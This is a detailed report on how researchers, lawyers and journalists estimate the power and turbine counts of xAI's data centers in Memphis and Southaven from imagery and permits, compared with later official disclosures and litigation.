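# Open-source investigations of frontier AI data centers, 2024 to 2026

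## How outsiders estimate the size of an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the computers used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The usual measure of its size is electrical power, because a site can run only as many chips as it can power and cool. The largest campuses are reaching one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates a gigawatt to the power used by about a million American homes.

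Since 2024, research groups, analysts, journalists and environmental lawyers have tried to estimate the size of frontier AI data centers using satellite images, aircraft, drones, permits and company filings. People with inside knowledge have since disclosed some of the actual figures in securities filings, utility statements and court records. Comparing the estimates with these figures shows how reliable the estimates are for different quantities.

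### Why the figures are scarce

No public source lists the power use of each American data center. On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of every site designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). But the agency would publish only aggregate results, which would not show how much power any single campus uses. An earlier EIA survey, of cryptocurrency miners in 2024, stopped after two companies sued, Kearney reported for Reuters. In March 2026, the agency began pilot studies in three regions where it had identified 196 companies (EIA, 2026). Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that the studies were voluntary and that a company could satisfy them by reporting on one data center.

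Local officials often know more about a project than outsiders do, but they have often signed nondisclosure agreements. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his research partner found such agreements in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia data center projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Uphaus (2024), reporting on a student team at the same university, found that the agreements often cover a project's size and its energy and water demand, and sometimes the company's name. In Boyce, Louisiana, officials used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel" while negotiating over a campus, and residents who asked about it got no answer. The state announced the project, with a first phase of 300 MW, only after the local board had approved the deal.

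Developers have several reasons for using nondisclosure agreements. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, writes that they want to keep competing towns from learning which properties they are considering, and to protect tenants' names, financing terms and engineering designs. The chief executive of Applied Digital, the developer in Boyce, Louisiana, told NPR that his main concern was securities law, because news of a new campus is inside information at a listed company. Several of these reasons no longer apply once the developer has picked a site and announced it. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, did not use nondisclosure agreements for a $10 billion data center and posted its agreements on power and water use online. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all promised during 2026 to stop using nondisclosure agreements with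 local governments, though Saxena notes that the promises do not always cover partners and contractors.

### Who wants to know, and who looks

Residents want to know how a site will affect their bills, water and air, but some cannot even see it. In Southaven, Mississippi, black privacy fabric covers the fence around the power plant that feeds one of the data centers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while the noise carries into nearby homes, Scientific American reported. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, are Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Two of the investigators work mainly on such local questions. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, had the gas turbines at Colossus 1 photographed from a plane in March 2025. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom that covers energy and climate, has flown drones over Southaven. Others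 are teaching residents to investigate sites themselves. In Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a trainer traces the outline of an Amazon project from a trade magazine's picture to lay over maps of land cover and power lines.

Regulators need to know how much power a data center will use to set tariffs, and utilities need to know it to plan grid connections. Both now work from estimates. Investors want to know whether a site will open on time, and several firms sell them this information. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI supply chain, sells a data center model that draws on satellite images, and has reported that Colossus 2 grew from nothing to 200 MW in six months. SynMax monitors construction projects by satellite and flies thermal drones over some of them to correct their listed status. Cleanview tracks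 data centers and the power projects that supply them.

Rival companies also observe AI data centers. The Information reported that employees of a competing data center business flew over Colossus 1 several times in a propeller plane, taking photographs and video. Musk's speed in building the site had unsettled the leaders of OpenAI and other competitors.

People who study AI governance have a longer-term interest in these estimates because the amount of computing at a site limits what AI systems its owner can train there, and governments may one day sign agreements that somebody has to verify. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, opened a public database of large AI data centers in November 2025. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that has long analyzed satellite images of nuclear sites, published a guide to doing the same for data centers,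 *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The guide cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation concedes that images cannot show what is inside a building, but defends them as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

### What a camera can resolve

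Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same spot every five days, and anyone can download the images for free. Their resolution is 10 meters, meaning each pixel covers a square of ground 10 meters wide, so a hall 300 meters long and 100 meters wide appears as 30 by 10 pixels. Outsiders can use these images to date the clearing of land and the completion of a roof, but can learn little else from them.

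In an image with 50-centimeter pixels, a hall measuring 300 by 100 meters fills 600 by 200 pixels. According to the Federation of American Scientists' guidelines, an analyst can pick out most of the large outdoor equipment at this resolution, including substations, cooling towers, backup generators and gas turbines. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are harder to see because each is perhaps a meter across, or two pixels, and counting them takes a resolution of about 30 centimeters or finer.

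Commercial suppliers such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor charge from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer for satellite images. A recent, sharp image of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth has sharp images for free, but they are usually old, and the user cannot choose the date. Old images undercount the buildings on a campus that adds one every few months.

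Clouds can obscure any of these images. Planes and drones can fly beneath most clouds and photograph equipment from the side, but someone has to go to the site. Thermal satellite images, which show surface heat, are much coarser than visible-light ones. The best commercial ones have a resolution of 3.5 meters. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales pitch to investors for such images, Satellite Vu promises monitoring regardless of weather. That promise is overstated, because clouds also block infrared light.

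### One campus from above

The long, flat-roofed halls of an AI data center are the easiest parts to find in overhead images, but among the least informative. A warehouse can have the same footprint, though it will have trucks and loading bays along its edges where a data center has machinery. Floor area is a poor guide to power because racks differ so much in how much they use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives more than 100 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, against about 10 for an ordinary rack. Overhead images of a finished building also don't show which chips are inside or who is renting them. Images taken before the roof goes on sometimes help, because the foundations can show where the rows of racks will stand.

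The substation is the gray concrete lot at one corner of the site, filled with boxes, cables and thin steel frames. Its transformers lower the voltage of the public grid to a level the campus can use. A finished substation is good evidence that a grid connection exists or soon will. Overhead images don't show its rating or how much power the utility has agreed to send through it, and it may serve the factory next door. In China and the Gulf states, the entire substation may be inside a building.

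The cooling equipment around the halls is more useful, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and the heat has to go outdoors. Liquid carries the heat from the chips to a water loop. An air-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator, can then release it into the outside air. From above, this chiller looks like a long box with rows of small fans. A cooling tower evaporates water instead, and has fewer and much larger fans, several feet across. The chillers that work with cooling towers usually stand indoors, out of view. An analyst can use the number of units and the number and size of their fans to estimate the site's cooling capacity, which is the most heat it can remove, and from that the computing load it could support. Epoch AI has built a statistical model to do this.

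Cooling capacity gives only an upper limit on how much power a data center is using. Operators install spare units, and they may install cooling months before the chips arrive. A still image also doesn't show how fast a fan is turning. The method works only when there is cooling equipment visible from outside. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

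Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the halls and look like pale shipping containers without fans. The image shows how many there are, and the air quality permit, which the operator normally needs because diesel exhaust pollutes, lists the power of each. Multiplying the two often gives a figure close to the site's peak demand, because operators often buy enough backup to carry the whole site. Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI sites, so a site with few generators may be small, or its operator may be willing to let part of it lose power during an outage.

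The last item is a yard of gas turbines, which are bigger machines with round exhaust stacks and square air intakes. They supply behind-the-meter power, electricity that the site generates for itself instead of drawing from the public grid. If analysts can identify the turbine model, they can use the number of turbines to calculate the plant's nameplate capacity, the maximum output its makers rated it for. Ordinary photographs don't show which turbines are running, but thermal images can. Many campuses have no turbines, and those that do may have them off site. For example, Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven.

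Permits and images each provide information the other lacks. A permit can describe buildings that do not exist yet, but plans change. An image shows what workers have installed, but estimates of what that equipment can do have a wide margin of error.

### Four layers of power

Even a perfect estimate can look wrong beside a correct disclosure, because "the power of a data center" has several meanings. Epoch AI has worked out typical ratios between them, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Take a small site whose AI chips draw 1 MW at full load:

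| Layer | What it includes | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The AI chips alone | 1.00 MW |
| GPU server power | Chips plus the other processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers | 1.53 MW |
| IT power | Servers plus separate storage, switches between servers and management machines | 1.74 MW |
| Facility power | All computing equipment plus cooling, power conversion losses and lighting | 2.44 MW |

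The last step multiplies IT power by 1.4 to get facility power. Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Published PUE is normally an average over a period of operation. The ratio used here is peak PUE, which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It tends to be a little higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies, whose buildings waste less power, and 1.4 for most others.

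An operator may report 1.74 MW and a utility 2.44 MW for the same building. Both may be right, even though the second figure is 40 percent higher, if the operator counts only IT power and the utility counts power for the whole facility. NPR's report gives 300 MW as the power draw of the first phase of the Louisiana campus in Boyce, but doesn't specify whether this is IT power or facility power. If the peak PUE is 1.4, the site will need 420 MW if the figure is IT power, whereas the computers will get about 214 MW if it is facility power.

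Figures published by a single investigator at two dates can also measure different things. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it emphasized facility power. By mid-2026 it emphasized IT power, reporting 15.7 GW across 99 sites and adding that facility power was 20 to 50 percent higher.

Investigators can then convert the power estimate into computing capacity, which they often express in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. To do this they have to know or guess the type of chip, because newer chips do more work per watt. The computing estimate therefore includes any error in the power estimate, plus any error about the type of chip.

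### What counts as a test

A company's later disclosure tests an outside estimate only if the estimate was published first and both figures describe the same measure of power at the same date and stage of construction. The estimate must also not have relied on the company's own number, because a match would then not be independent confirmation.

Many apparently successful estimates fail as independent tests of the method. The Federation of American Scientists examined three substations in an October 2025 image of Colossus 1. The Memphis utility had already given the planned capacity of one as 150 MW. A newer one was about the same size, so the Federation inferred another 150 MW and called the result "broadly accurate". The inference is sensible, but it relied on the utility's figure for the first substation, and the utility had announced the additional 150 MW in May 2025, before the image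 was taken.

Cleanview's figure for Colossus 1 has a similar weakness. The firm judged from satellite images that the second substation was complete, and concluded that the site had 300 MW of grid power. A later document could confirm or refute that the substation was complete, but the 300 MW figure came from the utility rather than the images.

Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model after comparing it with sites where it had some other evidence of capacity, and it acknowledges that the largest error was higher before the adjustment. The model's close agreement with those sites is therefore partly a result of the adjustment, and a fair test requires sites that were not used to tune the model.

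## Counting gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data center

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis. When xAI moved in during the summer of 2024, the local utility could supply only about 8 MW from an existing substation, so the company brought in gas turbines to generate its own electricity. Turbines are relatively easy to count at a data center because they stand outdoors and each has its own exhaust. Outsiders counted the ones at Colossus 1 several times over the next two years, and people close to the company eventually gave some numbers too.

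### The first counts, summer 2024

In July 2024, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis counted 14 mobile generators in satellite images of the site. He believed they were from VoltaGrid, a supplier of portable power plants, and estimated that each could produce 2.5 MW. Tom's Hardware reported that the generators and the grid supply together provided 43 MW. Patel said the full cluster would need either more generators or an early grid connection.

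The Southern Environmental Law Center made the first formal count on August 26, in a letter to the Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis. In *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), the center's lawyers listed at least 18 turbines, plus three that did not seem to be operating yet, based on satellite images supplied by Planet. The images did not show the model, but four of the turbines were visible from the property line, and a newspaper photograph identified them as SMT-130s, made by Solar Turbines and rated at 16 MW each. The lawyers could not identify the other 14, so they used a reported figure of 2.5 MW each. A footnote traced that figure to a news story about a post by an X user with no connection to xAI, evidently Patel. The total came to about 100 MW.

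The count of small turbines proved correct, but their rating was too low. They were Caterpillar units of 5.2 MW each, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of permit and court documents. With the small turbines at that rating, all 18 turbines could produce about 137 MW, so the law center's total was more than a quarter too low. The law center's figure for the small units matched Patel's only because the center had taken it from Patel.

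### Thirty-five turbines, and a dispute over how many were on

In January 2025, xAI applied for an air permit for 15 turbines. According to Gas Outlook, the application covered only the turbines that xAI called permanent, so it did not show how many were already on site.

To find out, the law center turned to SouthWings, an organization of volunteer pilots. Steve Jones photographed the site from one of its flights, and the Federation of American Scientists dates one of his pictures to March 31. The law center released the photographs on April 9. They showed 35 turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 422 MW. Data Center Dynamics compared this with a nearby 425 MW gas plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company.

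The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, responded within days. He said he had talked to the xAI team, the local television station WREG reported. The Taipei Times (2025) quoted him as saying of the turbines, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on." He added that the others were in storage on the site. Young therefore accepted the law center's count of the turbines installed and disputed only how many were running, which the photographs could not show because they were taken in visible light.

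The Southern Environmental Law Center arranged a second flight, this time with a thermal camera. Its chronology, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, dates the images to April 24, the day before the county's public hearing on the permit. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat.

### Reading heat from a plane

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which increases with their temperature. A running gas turbine releases exhaust at several hundred degrees Celsius, which appears in a thermal image as a bright spot against much cooler ground. A turbine that has been off for a day is about as warm as the trailer it stands on. The analyst uses ordinary photographs to find every turbine, then checks the thermal image to see which are hot.

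The turbines are hard to count in thermal satellite images. ProPublica describes them as roughly the size of a semitrailer, so each is narrower than one pixel in images from even the best commercial thermal satellites, and turbines parked side by side would blur into one warm patch. Thermal images taken from a low-flying plane show each exhaust separately.

A cold turbine is certainly off, while a hot one is probably running but may have shut down an hour earlier, since heavy metal parts take a long time to cool. Patrick Anderson, a senior attorney at the law center, allowed for this when he told CNN, in a report carried by the Egypt Independent, that the heat suggested the turbines were operating. By May 8, the Southern Environmental Law Center's press release *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) stated without that qualification that nearly all of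 the 35 "were running". The stronger wording is probably right, because the mayor's figure could hold at the time of the flight only if 18 of the 33 hot turbines were all cooling down.

Young had spoken earlier in the month, before the flight, so xAI could in principle have been running 15 turbines that weekend and 33 when the images were taken. He may also have confused the company's current operations with its plans, since 15 was the number in the permit application. The thermal count makes his description of the other 20 as stored equipment very hard to believe, but one flight cannot establish how many turbines ran on an average day.

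### From a count to megawatts and tons

The law center calculated its 422 MW total by adding up the ratings of all 35 turbines. The 33 hot turbines could produce about 10 MW less than that if the two cold ones were small Caterpillars, or about 33 MW less if they were SMT-130s.

Either way, the result is an upper limit. A turbine can run below its rated output, and an operator without a strong grid connection has good reason to run more turbines than it needs, so that the computers stay on if one fails. Other evidence suggests that xAI was doing this. The first phase of Colossus 1 took 150 MW from the grid once it was connected, and the company had asked the utility for 300 MW in all. If the site was using between 150 and 300 MW in April, nearly all of it from the turbines, they were running on average at between 37 and 75 percent of their combined capacity of roughly 400 MW. A thermal image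 of the exhausts would not distinguish partial from full output without careful calibration for each turbine model, and nobody published such a calibration.

Pollution estimates are less direct than turbine counts because they multiply the machines' capacity by an assumed emission rate and assume that they run all year. The law center calculated that the 35 turbines emitted between 1,200 and 2,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would make the site the largest industrial source of these smog-forming gases in Memphis, according to Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines*. The emission rate depends heavily on pollution controls. Wittenberg (2025), in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*, reported for E&E News that none of the 35 had the controls that federal rules typically require, and that catalytic equipment xAI planned to add later would cut nitrogen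 oxides in the exhaust from 9 parts per million to 2. A turbine's hot spot in an infrared image looks the same with or without these controls. The county's eventual permit put the potential emissions of 15 turbines at 87 tons a year, or about 6 tons each, compared with 34 to 60 tons each in the law center's estimate for the uncontrolled machines.

The law center cites a study based on NASA data that found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide in the city's air after xAI arrived, while xAI's lawyers later pointed to public monitoring data and argued that the air had improved, the Memphis Flyer reported. Neither comparison separates the turbines' emissions from other pollution.

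### What people close to xAI disclosed

xAI did not answer when ProPublica asked how many turbines were powering the site. The nearest things to a later disclosure came from people who had spoken with the company or worked for it.

Statements by Young and by Shannon Lynn, xAI's environmental consultant, support the law center's count of 35 installed turbines. Young gave that figure after talking to xAI, and later told WREG that the company had had 35. Lynn argued in a webinar that the turbines on site needed no permits. Wittenberg's account of this argument, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), also gives the number as 35, but in Wittenberg's words rather than Lynn's. Both men spoke for the company's side after the law center had published its count, and they may have repeated it. But neither corrected the number, though they had every reason to if it was too high.

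The evidence on how many turbines were running is less direct. In early May, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that managed xAI's public relations in the city, issued a statement. *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) said that the first phase of the data center was now on grid power and that xAI would remove the temporary turbines that had supplied it. "About half of the operating turbines" would keep running for the second phase until another substation opened in the fall, and would then become backup. Young later said that the company would keep 15 turbines for backup. If he and the Chamber meant the same machines, about 30 had been operating, which is close to the thermal count. If only 15 had been operating, as he claimed in April, half would have been seven or eight. The Chamber gave no number and "about half" is imprecise,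 but its statement is the most relevant one from xAI's side for checking the thermal count.

Official records are of little help, partly because the county health department held that temporary turbines needed no permit, so there was no permit file for them. In August 2024 the department said it had no written records about them.

The companies that rented out the turbines must know how many they delivered, but they have published little that is specific enough to test the count. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, xAI's main turbine lessor, told investors that it had operated about 760 MW of equipment in the third quarter of 2025, up from about 150 MW a year earlier (Solaris, 2025). These totals cover the whole company, and by that quarter xAI had removed many of its Memphis turbines and was installing others in Mississippi. A proper test of the count would need a more specific record, such as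 a delivery list or fuel bill for April 2025.

Some later mentions of the thermal count rely on the same imagery and do not independently confirm it. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, published in April 2026, refers to the law center's thermal imagery of more than 30 turbines running.

### From 35 turbines to 12

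The temporary turbines were removed in stages. Young told CNN, in a report that KEYT carried, that 12 left in May 2025, which would leave 23. In the WREG interview, he said 21 remained. In the appeal it filed that July, the law center counted at least 22 turbines operating on July 2, at least 11 of them outside the new permit. The dates do not match exactly, but the two sides' counts, which had differed by 18 turbines in April, were now within one or two of each other.

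On June 17, between these counts, the law center notified xAI that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. The Clean Air Act requires private groups to give 60 days' notice before suing. xAI had begun removing turbines before the notice, and the Chamber had linked the removals to the new grid connection, so it is hard to know how much the threat of a lawsuit contributed. The law center's chronology places the removal of all the unpermitted turbines after the notice. Pressure from the photographs may also have contributed, as the Federation of American Scientists believes.

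The county issued its permit on July 2 for 15 SMT-130 turbines. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists each turbine at about 16.5 MW, so together they could produce about 247 MW.

Later satellite images have shown fewer turbines. SemiAnalysis counted 12 SMT-130s at Colossus 1 in September 2025, and equipment lists from legal disclosures matched its figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway*. The Federation found 12 in an image from October 19. Cleanview also found 12 in an image from May 13, 2026, and put their combined capacity at 198 MW.

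The Federation concluded from its image that xAI was operating fewer turbines than the permit allowed. This did not require a thermal image, because the site had only 12 turbines and the permit allowed 15. Checking a limit on numbers was much easier than the law center's task in April, when the dispute was over machines that everyone agreed were there. Checking whether xAI stays within the permit's emissions limits requires the company's own records. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, the permit requires the company to log nitrogen oxide emissions every month but not to install continuous monitors.

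### Whether the turbines needed permits

xAI had no air permit until July 2025. When the law center asked for the records in the summer of 2024, the county replied that it had neither permits nor applications for the address. The dispute was over whether the company needed a permit for any of the turbines, so the number of turbines doesn't settle whether they were legal. Several accounts confuse the count with the legal question. Data Center Dynamics wrote in April 2025 that xAI had more than double the 15 turbines it was permitted to operate, and the Federation wrote that the company had been offered permits for 15 in 2024.

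xAI's side relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. In August 2024 a person close to the company told the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) that it could run the turbines "by right for 364 days". Lynn made the same argument the following spring. The county set out its version in writing on the day it issued the permit: temporary turbines of any size were "nonroad engines", a category meant for movable machinery, and the rules for stationary sources of pollution did not apply to them.

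The law center replied that under federal law, this category excludes any engine covered by the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) performance standards for new sources. Those standards apply to turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour, including turbines mounted on a vehicle. An SMT-130 burns about 155 million. In 2024, the law center had estimated 25 million for each of the 14 small turbines, assuming they were 2.5 MW machines. The correct figure was about 60 million, but both figures are above the threshold, so the error did not affect the argument. In June 2025, Anderson added that even if the exemption existed, more than 364 days had passed, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI responded that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously.

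On July 16 the law center appealed the permit to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board, on behalf of the NAACP (2025) and a Memphis environmental group, Young, Gifted & Green. The number of turbines mattered to this appeal. The county had treated the 15 permanent turbines as a new, minor source of pollution. The law center argued that the 11 others still on site in July could by themselves emit at least 560 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the threshold for a major source. It said the county should therefore have imposed the much stricter rules for expanding a major source.

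The board heard the case for seven hours on December 15, 2025. The Tri-State Defender reported that a lawyer for xAI called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and that the health department's lawyer said the EPA had told the department the turbines needed no permit. The board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot because xAI had removed the temporary turbines, which left the permit in place. The law center complained that the board had not considered the law. Because of the dismissal, the board also made no finding on how many turbines had run in Memphis, or for how long.

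When the EPA revised its standards for new turbines a month later, in January 2026, it stated that portable and temporary ones need permits too, according to the law center. The center regards this as a rejection of the county's reasoning. By then xAI was running another set of trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, again without an air permit.

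## Drone counts of turbines in Southaven, Mississippi

xAI's Southaven power plant supplies Colossus 2, which is about a mile away on the Tennessee side of the state line. MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, acquired the 114-acre site in July 2025. According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), xAI planned a permanent 1.2 GW gas plant there and wanted to run trailer-mounted turbines until it had a permit for that plant. On July 29 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), the state's pollution regulator, agreed that the trailer-mounted turbines would not need permits. The first three arrived on August 1.

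Outside counts are easier to check in Southaven than in Memphis because MDEQ asked xAI for details of the turbines. Shannon Lynn of Trinity Consultants, who had also defended the Memphis turbines, answered for xAI in emails that the NAACP's lawyers later obtained through public records requests. In July 2026, the state and MZX Tech signed an order listing every turbine, its capacity and the date it arrived. The list comes from the company and the dates may be off by a few days, but it provides a nearly correct figure to compare with each outside count.

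### The first 18 turbines

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis counted seven turbines at the site and estimated their capacity at 35 MW each, or 245 MW in total. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 18 turbines there by August 29, 2025. Seven were SMT-130s, the model with the Memphis permit, and 11 were larger TM2500s. Together they had a nameplate capacity of 405 MW, so SemiAnalysis found fewer than half of the turbines and about 60 percent of the capacity. It may have used an image that was a few weeks old. Six of the larger turbines were on site on August 27 and ten were there a day later, so an image from about then could show seven. Or SemiAnalysis may have counted the seven SMT-130s and assigned them twice their actual rating.

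Steve Jones, who had photographed the Memphis turbines, flew over Southaven with SouthWings on October 31. His photographs show 18 turbines, which matches the state's list. His thermal image shows at least nine of them (five SMT-130s and four TM2500s) running. Five days later, Lynn wrote to MDEQ that all the units were operating with pollution controls. The image and Lynn's statement can both be true, because Lynn was describing the equipment in service and the image shows which turbines were hot at one moment.

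Lynn gave the capacity of these 18 turbines as 400.5 MW in September and 354 MW in November. The state's list suggests a reason, since it gives both nameplate capacity and the output that xAI expects in local weather, which for an SMT-130 are 16.48 MW and 13 MW. The NAACP's lawyers used the lower ratings for the next total, 495 MW for 27 turbines with a nameplate capacity of about 576 MW. The Southern Environmental Law Center had used nameplate ratings for its 422 MW total in Memphis, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 495 MW.

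### What Floodlight's drone recorded

By early January 2026, xAI had 27 turbines in Southaven. Late that month Evan Simon, a producer at Floodlight, filmed them with a thermal camera on a drone, and several experts analyzed the images. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, published with the Guardian, reported that 15 of the 27 were running.

Simon's count of 15 running turbines fits what the company had told the state. On December 11, Lynn wrote that the first 18 turbines were operational and that the other nine would not run until they had pollution controls. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) adds that on January 8 workers had not finished installing those controls on the new SMT-130s. If xAI kept its word, no more than about 18 turbines could have been running when Simon flew. Floodlight had obtained public records showing that xAI had used 18 since at least November.

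Satellite images from the following weeks show the same 27 turbines but not which ones were running. Without a thermal image, it is easy to mistake the number installed for the number running. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, the company said in January that it was running 27, but Lynn's emails and the drone footage both suggest that this was the number installed.

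Simon filmed the turbines nearly two weeks after the EPA repeated, in a rule published on January 15, that turbines like these need permits. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, reviewed the footage and told Floodlight, "That is a violation of the law."

### Satellite counts fall behind

The NAACP's lawyers kept counting turbines in satellite images through the spring. The table compares the outside counts with the state's list.

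| Date | Observer | Method | Present | Running | Present on the state's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Satellite | 7 | Not visible | 18 |
| October 31, 2025 | SouthWings | Plane, with thermal camera | 18 | At least 9 | 18 |
| January 3, 2026 | NAACP | Aerial image | At least 27 | Not visible | 26 |
| Late January 2026 | Floodlight | Drone, with thermal camera | 27 | 15 | 27 |
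| February 9, 2026 | NAACP | Satellite | At least 27 | Not visible | 27 |
| March 3, 2026 | NAACP | Satellite | At least 27 | Not visible | 27 |
| April 7, 2026 | NAACP | Satellite | At least 27 | Not visible | 37 |
| April 14, 2026 | NAACP | Satellite | 33 | Not visible | 37 |

The counts were accurate until March and then too low. Between March 24 and April 3, xAI brought in ten more turbines of 30 MW each. The lawyers counted none of them in the April 7 image and six in the image taken a week later. The earlier figure is still technically correct because it was given as "at least". The uncounted turbines may have been on site but not yet assembled, which would make them hard to tell from other trailers and containers. Six of the ten were Mitsubishi FT8s and four were TM2500s, so it is also possible that the lawyers recognized only one of the two models.

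The NAACP's totals of 18 and 27 turbines matched the list, but by the time it published them, its lawyers had Lynn's emails and knew how many turbines to look for. The lawyers had no such list for the turbines that arrived in the spring, and SemiAnalysis probably had none in September. Those counts were all too low, by 11 to 61 percent.

Publication delays made the error larger. On May 6, the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) still gave the total as 33, based on the April 14 image. xAI had added at least 15 turbines after that image was taken, and the state's list shows at least 52 on site by May 6.

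### The official figures

Officials and company representatives gave these totals for the site:

| Date | Source | Turbines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | Lynn, email to MDEQ | 18 | 400.5 MW |
| November 4, 2025 | Lynn, email to MDEQ | 18 | 354 MW |
| December 11, 2025 | Lynn, email to MDEQ | 27, expected by December 18 | 495 MW |
| May 2026 | MDEQ, to Mississippi Today | 46 | Not given |
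| By June 10, 2026 | Lynn's new list, in a court filing | 57 | Not given |
| July 14, 2026 | Emails between regulators and xAI's side, reported by Reuters | 59 | Not given |
| July 30, 2026 | Order between the state and MZX Tech | 69 | 1,776 MW nameplate, or 1,702 MW in local weather |

Satellite counts go out of date within weeks at a site growing this fast, but the official totals were often out of date too. Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reported that MDEQ gave the figure of 46 after the NAACP had asked for an injunction over 33 turbines. The order's list shows more than 50 on site by then. The NAACP's lawyers told the court in June that a disclosure of May 6 "was outdated the moment it was sent", the Memphis Flyer reported. The list shows 67 turbines on the day Reuters published the figure of 59.

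With 69 turbines, the temporary plant had about one and a half times the capacity of the permanent one it was standing in for. None of these totals shows how much electricity the turbines generated. xAI came closest to disclosing that in August 2026, when it asked the court not to shut the plant down and warned that without power from the site "Grok would largely cease to function", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). The warning about Grok, xAI's chatbot, confirms that the company depended heavily on the turbines, though xAI had an interest in stressing the harm.

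### Mobile or stationary

Mississippi's air rules exempt "mobile sources" from permits but do not define the term. In its July 2025 letter, MDEQ relied on the facts that each turbine would stay on a flatbed trailer and would leave within 12 months.

However, the EPA's rule of January 15, 2026, which revised the performance standards for new stationary turbines, treats a turbine as stationary if it does not move while it works, even if it sits on a trailer. The agency added that it had historically regulated portable turbines as stationary sources, not as nonroad engines, the category Shelby County had used in Memphis. Exempting them, it wrote, "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". MDEQ told Floodlight that nothing in the rule changed its decision under Mississippi's regulations. The EPA would not discuss enforcement and said that permits were a matter for state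 and local authorities.

The NAACP's lawyers argued that federal rules determine the meaning of "mobile source". Those rules limit the term to motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines, and the lawyers ruled out nonroad engines with the same argument the law center had used in Memphis. They also found no exemption for temporary plants in Mississippi's rules, which instead provide for permits covering a plant that will be at each of several sites only temporarily. The turbines also did not look mobile, since an SMT-130 is almost 100 feet long and weighs over 200,000 pounds, and xAI had set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines.

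The state's order in July 2026 weakened the argument that the turbines were temporary by letting 13 of the 14 SMT-130s run past the 12-month limit, until the end of December. MDEQ granted the extension because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant, and defended it by saying that these units have catalytic controls that can meet the permanent plant's permit limits. In the same document, MDEQ and MZX Tech agreed that the company had not violated Mississippi's permit rules.

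### The lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on April 14, 2026. The Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, a nonprofit environmental law group, represented them. The plaintiffs asked the court to halt the turbines until they had permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation.

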